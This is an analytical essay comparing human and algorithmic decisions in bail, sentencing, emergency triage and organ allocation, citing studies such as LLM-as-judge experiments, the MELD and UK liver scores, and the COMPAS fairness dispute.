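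For the second experiment, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, reused a test that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. It concerned a car crash in which the driver badly injured his passenger, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages. Under Nebraska law the passenger would receive $750,000 for harms such as pain and disfigurement, while Kansas law capped this amount at $250,000. Half the judges were told to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the crash happened. The others had a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both the driver and the passenger lived.

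In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters had marked as correct, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%. The weakest models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, scored 50%. In one version of the file, the judges split 54 to 46, so half a million dollars depended on which judge decided the case.

Posner and Saran decline to say that GPT-5 was the better judge. They doubt that the looser standard has one right answer, because the legal materials allow a court to depart from the law of the parties' home state for several reasons. This explains only part of the gap, since the judges still averaged only about 77% across the four versions with the firm rule.

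The judges' departures from the law also leaned against the damages cap. The law called for the cap in 46% of their cases and they applied it in 31%, which suggests that many thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation. Klerman and Spamann ran their test in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the constitutional right to a jury trial. That ruling doesn't show that the judges had been right to avoid the cap while it was law, but it makes "error" a poor description of what they did.

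In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o behaved much like a group of law students who took the same test. Posner used this result in an April 2026 lecture, asking, in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The question is effective, but it relies on the students' inexperience. Both the students and the model were willing to follow precedent and ignore a defendant's charm, so a defendant without charm might well prefer them as judges.

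Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) studied sentencing. It had 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) sentence the same two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and they were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. But a machine that always gave the judges' average would score perfectly on the second measure, however harsh or lenient the judges were as a group. The comparison can show that models are less noisy, but concluding that they are more accurate requires assuming that the judges are right on average.

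### Two years of scatter or one year of bias

Suppose, then, that the judges are right on average. Each defendant deserves some particular sentence, and the judges' sentences scatter around it with a standard deviation of two years. A machine has no scatter at all but gives every defendant exactly one year too much. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which squares each mistake and takes the average. It splits neatly in two:

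mean squared error = bias² + variance

The judges have a bias of 0 and a variance of 2² = 4, so their error is 4. The machine has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0, so its error is 1. On this outcome metric the machine is four times as good, but it wrongs every defendant in the same direction.

If the judges' mistakes follow a bell curve, then among 1,000 defendants about 160 get at least two years too many, and some of them get four or five. The judges impose about 800 years of undeserved prison in total, and sentence other defendants to about 800 years less than they deserve. The machine imposes 1,000 years of undeserved prison and gives nobody too short a sentence. So someone who cares only about excessive punishment, and counts each undeserved year equally, should prefer the judges. The machine has a lower squared error because squaring makes one mistake of four years as bad as sixteen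 mistakes of one year. That weighting may be right, since four wasted years may well ruin a life that one would not, but choosing it is a moral judgement, even though squared error looks like a neutral statistic.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee justice. In the car-crash experiment, GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right every time under the looser standard and wrong every time under the firm rule. Its overall score of 50% was about the same as the judges', but its decisions had no noise, so a litigant who resubmitted a wrongly decided case would have got the same wrong result each time.

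Critics reply, reasonably, that a steady bias is easier to fix than scatter. Subtracting a year from each of the machine's sentences would reduce its error to zero, but no single adjustment removes scatter. Courts could average the views of several judges, but they would need four independent judges on every case to bring the error down from 4 to the machine's 1. Somebody has to notice the bias before correcting it, though. Anyone who compares two sentences for the same file can see scatter, whereas a uniform extra year looks normal.

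Researchers have measured biases of this kind in language models. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details that should not matter, such as a defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast. This produced 177,100 sets of facts for 16 models to judge. They counted how often a sentence changed, which they called inconsistency, and whether the changes ran in a consistent direction, which they called bias. All the models showed both. The more inconsistent models tended to be less biased, and the models whose sentences were closest to those of the real courts tended to be more biased. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* reports that six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ ones, and that general instructions in the prompt reduced the gap without closing it. Few people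 would have guessed the direction of that bias, which is a reason to test for it before using one model for sentencing across a whole country.

The example is also generous to judges, since no one has shown that real judges are right on average. The 61 judges in the car-crash experiment shared a leaning against the cap, and their decisions also varied a good deal.

### Mercy, and who receives it

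Defenders of human judges can accept all the figures on noise and still object to calling the variation "unwanted". They argue that the people who write rules can't foresee every defendant, so part of a judge's job is to notice when a rule would be cruel in a particular case. Two burglars with the same record get the same score, even if one has spent the past year nursing a dying parent. If a judge gives them different sentences for that reason, the difference will look like noise if the data don't record the caregiving.

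There is evidence that language models are bad at balancing legal rules against justice in individual cases. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Posner and Saran found something similar when they told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It often mentioned the general's later work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. These are older models, and better ones may learn to balance law and justice, but the models that followed the law most closely in the car-crash test were also the newest.

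Critics answer that human mercy goes to the wrong people, or at least to an arbitrary selection of the right ones. The war-crimes experiment supports them. The judges who were easier on the sympathetic general never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a losing party would have had nothing to appeal against. The sympathetic general was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the leniency may have reflected partiality between nations rather than mercy towards remorse. And while remorse has a recognised place in sentencing, these judges were deciding guilt.

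Some influences on judges have nothing to do with the defendant. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research that found longer sentences for juveniles in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win. A lighter sentence after a win might look like mercy to the boy who receives it, but the extra time given after an upset loss is undeserved, and no theory of individual justice explains it. A more famous claim, that parole boards grow harsher as they wait for a meal break, has met serious objections, but the case against human judges doesn't depend on it.

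This reply weakens the defence of mercy as judges practise it, but not the principle of mercy. If two defendants deserve leniency and only one gets it, the other has a complaint. Refusing both would be consistent, but it would wrong two people instead of one, which is the same problem as the machine's extra year. The unevenness is a reason to require judges to explain their leniency, so that the next defendant can ask for the same. A court could then check whether leniency depends on remorse and hardship or on football results, and it could include the legitimate grounds in the instructions for any program it uses. Some will say that leniency on instruction isn't mercy, because mercy has to come from someone who could have refused it. That objection concerns what the act expresses and doesn't change how long the defendant serves.

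Posner himself would keep humans for the close calls. The Chicago law school quotes him as wanting "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". The cost objection has little force against this request, because a machine can add little accuracy in a case that could properly go either way. A rule that only humans may decide bail goes much further. New York's judges fell furthest behind the program on defendants whose cases, by the program's ranking, were not close.

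## What do human-only triage and allocation decisions cost?

Triage, which means sorting patients when a hospital can't treat everyone at once, combines a factual question with a moral one, as bail does. The factual question is how each patient will fare with and without treatment, and the moral question is whose claim comes first. The hospital can later check a prediction against what happened, but doctors who agree about every patient's chances can still disagree about who should have the last bed.

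Hardly anyone disputes that emergency departments should treat the most urgent patient first, so the difficulty is identifying that patient. In organ allocation, the priority itself is disputed, because everyone on the waiting list is seriously ill and there are too few livers and hearts for all of them.

### Nurses and software in the emergency department

In most American emergency departments, a nurse gives each arrival a level from I to V on the Emergency Severity Index, based partly on vital signs and partly on judgement. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared those levels with the care patients turned out to need in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals. The nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients, ranking them as less urgent than they were, and over-triaged 28.9%. They recognised only 66% of the critically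 ill. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals. Before adjustment for other differences, they were also higher for Black patients (4.0%) than for white patients (3.1%). However, the researchers judged the nurses' decisions by what happened later in the visit, which neither a nurse nor a machine could predict perfectly at triage.

Nurses also disagree with one another. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* reports that agreement between people using the standard scales is often only moderate, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement). In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals each graded 30 written cases. They got 59.6% right and rated 26.8% as less urgent than they were.

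In some studies, machine-learning tools have ranked patients by risk more accurately than conventional triage. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and pooled four that tested how well software identified adults who would need critical care or deteriorate. Given one such patient and one who stayed stable, the software ranked the first as riskier about 87% of the time. In the studies that allowed a direct comparison, it beat conventional triage by 6 to 12 percentage points on this measure. The reviewers projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. In a full department, a false alarm makes another patient wait, so how many false alarms one caught case is worth remains a moral question. The reviewers concluded that nobody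 had yet established that better ranking leads to better patient outcomes.

The largest hospital study, by Taylor and colleagues (2025) and summarised by the medical site iatroX, covered 174,648 visits at three sites where software advised the triage nurse. After the software was introduced, the share of critical-care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, or 43 more in every 1,000. The median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. The study was observational, and some of its researchers now work for the diagnostics company Danaher, according to the affiliations in Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*.

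A randomised trial found a much smaller effect. Dutch researchers assigned 1,303 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care in which the doctor also saw a machine-learning estimate of the patient's risk of death. According to ReachMD, the doctors rarely changed their plans, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups. But the doctors saw the estimate only after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan, so it could have little influence on their decisions.

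The most dramatic result comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), which compared 18,000 patients in Istanbul whose nurses used one of three triage systems. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with an AI tool called Infermedica than with the Manchester Triage System, a standard European scale. This is hard to take at face value. The study covered one hospital for 23 days and excluded everyone who arrived with unstable vital signs, yet the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.32 to 0.47, is narrow enough to imply several hundred deaths among the 12,000 patients in that comparison. Boğa concedes that the design can't firmly establish cause.

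In all three hospital studies, a nurse or doctor still made the decision. Researchers have tested machines alone mainly on records, with mixed results. *Can AI triage emergency room patients?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that when GPT-4 read the notes of 500 pairs of patients, it picked the sicker one 88% of the time and physicians did so 86% of the time. But Berthold (2024) explains in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* that the right answer was whatever level the triage nurse had assigned, so the test could not have shown that a machine was better than the nurses. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* describes another comparison, in which the most accurate AI model under-triaged 42.6% of the most urgent patients, while nurses under-triaged 3.4%. Newer models may well do better on both tests.

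Some primary care tools come closer to deciding alone because they advise patients directly. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies in which these tools' under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%. None of the studies attributed a serious injury to the software, though patients could still ignore its advice.

Decent evidence supports giving emergency triage nurses software to help them, but nobody has measured what a hospital loses by refusing to let the software decide without them.

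### Two patients and one bed

Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and two patients. A 30-year-old has a 60% chance of surviving without the bed and a 90% chance with it, and would then expect to live another 50 years. A 70-year-old has a 30% chance without the bed and an 80% chance with it, and would expect another 12 years.

- Saving the most lives means giving the bed to the 70-year-old, whose chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points. The 30-year-old's rises by 30.
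- Saving the most life-years means giving it to the 30-year-old, who gains 0.3 × 50 = 15 years on average. The 70-year-old gains 0.5 × 12 = 6.
- Treating the worst off first means giving it to the 70-year-old, who faces a 70% risk of death without the bed. The 30-year-old's risk is 40%.

With only two patients, two of the rules must agree, but changing one fact can alter which two. If the 70-year-old's chance with the bed were 50% instead of 80%, the bed would add only 20 percentage points. Saving the most lives would then favor the 30-year-old, while treating the worst off first would still favor the 70-year-old. People also disagree about who is worst off. Someone who thinks it is the person who has lived the fewest years would choose the 30-year-old in either case.

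Over 1,000 pairs like the original one, the life-years rule leads to 200 more deaths than the other two rules, but also 9,000 more years of life. A program could apply any of the three rules, and would apply it the same way at any hour. But the predictions, which everyone in this example agrees on, don't determine which rule to use, so a person has to choose the rule or let the program choose it.

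### Livers by formula

American doctors used to sort liver patients into three broad categories of severity, and waiting time broke the many ties, according to *Validation of the Model of End-Stage Liver Disease for Liver Transplant Allocation*. The sorting depended partly on opinion because doctors had to grade signs such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. In February 2002, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) replaced these categories. MELD predicts how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. It uses only three laboratory values, according to *Revision of MELD to Include Serum Albumin Improves Prediction of Mortality*. The sickest patient gets the next offer, so MELD applies the worst-off-first rule by formula.

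After the change, deaths on the American waiting list fell by 3.5%, and early survival after surgery stayed the same even though surgeons were operating on sicker people, according to *The Impact of the Introduction of MELD*. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that in the European countries that share organs through Eurotransplant, one-year mortality on the list fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007, after they had adopted the score. Mortality fell in both places, but before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the score from everything else that changed in those years.

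For more than twenty years, the MELD formula has largely determined which dying patient gets the next liver, and critics can fairly cite it as a delegation that medicine has accepted. The precedent is limited, though, because MELD is simple arithmetic, people chose the principle behind it, and doctors can still request a higher score for a patient whose calculated score is too low. A review board decides those requests, and UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes the guidance the board uses.

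Britain chose a different principle. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need, as *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains. Researchers then simulated rules based on need, on results after surgery and on the difference a transplant makes. The last of these reduced deaths on the list and saved the most life-years, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. Since March 2018 a national program has therefore ranked adult patients for most livers from brain-dead donors by a Transplant Benefit Score. It draws on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes, and in outline it is a subtraction:

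score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

This put younger patients at a disadvantage, even though they have the most years to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Both halves of the subtraction, survival with a transplant and survival without one, stop counting at five years. About 85% of patients live that long after a transplant, so nearly everyone gets credit for roughly four and a half years with a new liver, and the decades that a young patient might live after that are not counted. Patients' scores therefore differ mostly because of how long they are expected to survive without a transplant. Younger people tend to survive longer without one, so they score lower.

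For patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, the model predicted median survival with a transplant of 1,599 days for those aged 60 or over and 1,573 days for those aged 25 to 49, both close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The older patients' median score was almost twice as high, although standard measures of disease severity were the same in both groups. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

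The same limit reverses the answer in the example of the two patients. If only a survivor's first five years count, the 30-year-old gains 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 years from the bed and the 70-year-old gains 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The rule is still called a life-years rule, but it now picks the same patient as the rule of saving the most lives.

The developers used five years because they had data only for that period. A patient group had warned them in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would undervalue young lives. So a choice between old and young patients was made as a decision about data, and patients could not appeal against the result or have their doctors override it. A longer period would help, but it wouldn't simply put the youngest first. According to *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, patients under 30 gained 4.9 years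 from a transplant, those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.4, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.3, and those aged 70 and over gained 3.7. That calculation also stops after a set period, though a longer one, so it probably still understates what the youngest gain.

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with cancer would outlive an otherwise identical patient without it, and for the first three years cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. This was a factual error that better estimates could correct. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* dates the new estimates to October 2022, with a further adjustment in May 2023. Better estimates could not correct the five-year limit, because it determined which years of life the score would count.

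That took a review. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities asked for the calculation to be published and checked by independent experts. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. According to the charity's response, *NLOS*, the review's draft recommended a score based on need, an end to using age without adjustment, and an appeals process. Manas (2025) wrote in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and moving to implementation in December 2025.

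It is unclear whether the British formula saved lives overall. Before it was introduced, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that the figure afterwards ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year, and that survival a year after surgery did not change significantly. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the early gain came from sharing livers nationally, which doesn't require a benefit score.

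Defenders of clinical judgement have one good piece of evidence here. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline because it let doctors help patients whom the score had disadvantaged. But it helped only those whose doctors noticed the problem and had a suitable liver, while correcting the score would help all the patients it disadvantaged.

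### If people write the rule and machines apply it

As with bail, people could keep the moral choice by setting the priority rule, and delegate the rest. In emergency departments, this would keep almost all of the projected gain, since the software would predict urgency for a rule that people already accept. Deaths also fell after MELD was introduced, under a rule that people had chosen.

The remaining harm comes from people choosing badly or taking too long. Ten years passed between the warning about the five-year limit and the review's recommendations. More recently, British rules placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and children waited five times as long. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority from the following week, according to The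 News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Critics can reasonably count the children who waited under the old rule among those harmed by leaving such rules to committees.

It is much harder to show that a machine would have chosen a better priority rule. Predictions can be checked against which patients live or die, but people who disagree about a priority rule also disagree about what would count as success. In the example, one rule loses 200 lives and the other loses 9,000 years of life, and a critic who counts either loss against human choice has already assumed which rule is better. However, a rule that saves fewer lives and fewer life-years than another and does less for the worst off is bad on anyone's view. Using a machine to identify such a rule is valuable, and people could then change the rule without handing over the power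 to make it.

This division does not help a defender who wants a doctor to weigh each patient's claim afresh. Doctors would again differ in how they grade patients, and patients would suffer from the errors. For livers, this would mean returning to something like the system that the United States gave up in 2002.

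## Do claims that AI decides better rest on contestable measures?

It is hard to say which priority rule for organs is best, and many other comparisons behind the cost objection have the same problem. When critics say that a machine decides better, they mean that it does better on an outcome metric that somebody chose. A defender of reserving decisions for humans can accept that it does better on that metric and still object that, for some decisions, nobody has a metric that could show that the machine decides better.

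### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that person would have missed a hearing if released. The New York bail simulation therefore had to use the behaviour of released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

The inference goes wrong if judges notice something that the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 and jails 40 because of how they behaved in court. Of the 60 released, six miss their hearings, a rate of 10%. A program with only the files will predict the same rate for the 40 in jail, or four missed hearings. If the judge read those defendants correctly and their true rate is 30%, releasing them would lead to 12 missed hearings, so the simulation would make the program look better than it is. The inference is sound if the judge's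 impressions are worthless, and the study of bail overrides suggests that this is often the case.

Researchers can make part of the comparison without guesswork. When a program would jail someone whom a judge released, they can look up what that person did. That check supported the New York program's ranking of the riskiest defendants, but it doesn't show whether a program could safely release people whom judges jailed. If a court assigns cases at random, researchers can partly fill this gap by looking at how defendants behave when lenient judges release them and strict judges would have jailed them. This still doesn't help with defendants whom every judge jails.

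*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes similar gaps outside the courts. Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan, and a hiring program trained on existing staff has no data about the applicants a firm rejected. One program for predicting hospital readmission rated asthma patients as low risk. Their risk was low because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care, so a hospital that gave them less attention because of the score would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

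Decisions can also change the outcomes they depend on. Higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a court that sets high bail because of a high score may help make the score come true. By contrast, the decision to carry an umbrella depends on whether it will rain but doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no policy problem that was really like the umbrella. Even so, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems.

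Crash comparisons avoid most of this, since a driverless taxi either crashes or doesn't, and only the human benchmark has to be estimated.

### When cost stands for need

Even a complete record may measure the wrong thing. Developers often predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems used that prediction to measure how much care the patient needed.

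Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients had 3.8. The difference arose because the score used cost as a proxy for health needs. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Because they had worse access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, which lowered their scores.

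To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit that compared the program's predictions only with later bills might well have approved it. A contest between the program and doctors could have had the same defect. If it had been scored on predicting spending, the program would have had an advantage over any doctor trying to find the sickest patients.

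Courts have a similar problem, because they care about crimes but researchers can count only those that come to light. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as law-abiding may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the recorded difference between the groups will be misleading, and a program that reproduces it will look accurate.

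Critics can answer that developers can replace a bad proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because the program had an explicit target, which they could compare with medical records. A doctor's idea of need also relies on proxies, such as how ill a patient looks, but is much harder to inspect.

Measuring illness instead of cost would solve only part of the problem. The extra care is meant to help patients, and the health systems assumed that the sickest would benefit most. Wang and colleagues describe a student whom a program correctly rates as likely to drop out, but who is leaving only because of a move to another city. Help with coursework would do more for a student who was failing.

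### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of those rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

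Both were right. Chouldechova explains why with an identity, an equation that holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

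Suppose the program is used on two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group reoffends, and a fifth of the second does. In each group, 60% of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and the program misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Half reoffend | A fifth reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
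| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group where half reoffend as in the other group. The program flags more people in that group, so it wrongly flags more people there, out of a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. This difference alone would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one if, in both groups, COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders and the same share of defendants it flagged as high risk had reoffended. The actual rates were about 45% and 23%, a wider gap, because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge narrowed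 the gap but did not remove it.

No redesign can satisfy both measures of fairness while the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. To lower the Black false positive rate to the white one without changing how likely flagged defendants are to reoffend, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. A court could instead set a higher cut-off for Black defendants. This would bring the error rates closer, but two defendants with the same score could get different decisions because of their race. Chouldechova thinks that unequal predictive values may be the best compromise in some cases. Choosing between these ideas of equal treatment is a moral decision that more data can't settle.

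The same arithmetic applies to a judge who decides whom to jail, so it gives no reason to prefer judges. But it does undermine any claim that a program is fairer when the evidence covers only one measure. More accurate predictions reduce the conflict. If 90% of the people flagged reoffended and the program missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 10% and 2.5%.

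### Scoring moral judgement

When a judge chooses between four years in prison and six, nothing that happens later shows which was right. Solove and Matsumi (2024) say in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that such decisions often have no right answer in a "cosmic answer key". A verdict of guilt can be correct or incorrect, but the right prison term depends partly on what punishment is for.

The 2025 and 2026 tests of language models as judges mostly compared them with people, or with answers that experimenters had marked as correct. Hu and colleagues did not need correct answers, because they could say that a defendant's sex should not change the prison sentence without knowing what the right sentence was. Their method can reveal unfair treatment, but it can't show that a model judges well, because a model that gave every defendant ten years would pass.

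Agreement with experts shows more, because a model that usually agrees with experienced judges has probably picked up on many of the considerations that matter to them and is unlikely to make grotesque mistakes in similar cases. But agreement can't show that a model is better than the experts. Suppose experts get 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A model that gets all 100 right agrees with them only 90 times, so it scores lower than a model that copies all their answers, including the 10 wrong ones.

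Averaging many experts' answers reduces random error but doesn't remove mistakes they share. A model that matched respectable opinion in 1800 would have scored well, even though that opinion accepted many practices that hardly anyone now defends. Agreement with the public has the same limitation. It can show whether people are likely to accept a model's decisions, which matters in a democracy, but people can accept unjust decisions.

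Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, considers how to tell which of two sentencing algorithms is better, assuming neither raises complaints about bias, secrecy or expense. Ryberg rejects comparing them by how closely they match human judges, because judges can be wrong. If a biased judge would impose eight months and an unbiased one six, a good algorithm should recommend six.

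It would be better to compare the algorithms with the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg finds this hard to dispute in principle but of little use in practice, because philosophers don't agree on a theory and the theories they have are too vague. A utilitarian would choose the sentence with the best consequences, but there often isn't enough evidence to tell whether six months would be better than seven. Retributivists, who think offenders should get the punishment they deserve, can say that one crime deserves more punishment than another without saying how much either deserves.

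Ryberg's last test is leniency. Theorists from rival schools agree that many offenders get too much punishment. Andreas von Hirsch, a retributivist, has argued that prison terms for the most serious crimes should seldom exceed five years. If these theorists are right, an algorithm that is more lenient than another in every case is probably better, at least within the range that courts are likely to consider. But the test can't rank two algorithms when each is harsher on some offenders.

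Ryberg gives an example in which one algorithm recommends 3, 6 and 8 months for three offenders and another recommends 4, 3 and 9, all of them too long. Suppose everyone agreed that each offender deserved 2 months. The first algorithm would impose 11 undeserved months in total and the second 10. But the first would be more lenient to two of the three offenders, its largest excess would be 6 months rather than 7, and its squared error would be slightly lower. So even complete agreement about what people deserve would not determine which algorithm was better.

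The philosopher Thomas Douglas has proposed getting round the disagreement by asking experts with different theories what the right sentences are, then preferring the algorithm that comes closer to their average. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, replies that the experts also disagree about whether to use prison at all, and that their theories often don't produce a number to average. Ryberg adds that if one theory recommends one year and another three, the two-year average is wrong according to both.

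That last objection seems too quick, because a court that doesn't know which theory is true could choose two years to avoid being wrong by two years. But this defence also depends on how error is measured. If the theories are equally likely to be true, the expected error is one year whichever of the three sentences the court chooses. Two years is the better choice only if one large mistake is worse than two mistakes half its size.

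People who accept a moral theory can use it to settle what counts as a better decision. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) argues that Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics can justify using risk-scoring algorithms in sentencing. Someone who rejects Singer's ethics would need a different argument.

### Prediction and "awful humans"

Wang and colleagues think that flaws like these should shift the burden of proof. They use the term "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts something about a person's future to inform a decision about them. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight for close study, including COMPAS and the health program that predicted costs.

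Wang and colleagues looked for seven flaws in each system. These were the gap between predictions and good decisions, the use of proxies, unequal results between groups, unrepresentative data, the limits of predicting people's lives, the lack of a proper way to contest decisions, and people's ability to game a score. They reported concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system, and concluded that such systems are illegitimate by default unless their developers can show that the systems avoid them.

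Some of Wang and colleagues' examples give good reason to distrust claims that AI decides better until outsiders have tested them. Epic, a healthcare technology company, said that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A later study of the tool in use found a score of 0.63. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. But in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts detain too many people.

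Their evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence of all seven flaws, though they attribute such gaps partly to secretive developers. More importantly, their argument gives little support to reserving decisions for humans. They suggest improving the algorithms, reforming institutions, holding lotteries among qualified applicants, or returning to simple categories, and none of these requires a person to weigh each case. They also concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative has serious harms of its own. The two sides disagree about whether human judgement is an alternative without such harms.

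Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should decide because people do it so badly. They reply that a machine changes what the decision is about, rather than making the same decision with fewer mistakes. In college admissions, it favours grades over unusual life experiences. In sentencing, it draws attention to the risk of reoffending and away from how much that risk should matter. A machine may therefore score better only because a court has replaced a hard question with an easier one.

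Some defenders of human decision-making argue that inconsistent human bias does less harm than a machine's consistent bias. This is persuasive where people get another chance. A job applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but if every firm uses the same program, the applicant faces the same bias at all of them. The argument is weaker for sentencing, because a defendant who gets a prejudiced judge doesn't benefit from other judges being fair.

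Their claim that machines can't make value judgements looks weaker now than it did in 2024, since language models can at least discuss competing considerations, even if the models Katz and Zamir tested balanced them badly. But even with a more capable model, we would still lack a set of correct answers to check its decisions against.

### Judges have no answer key either

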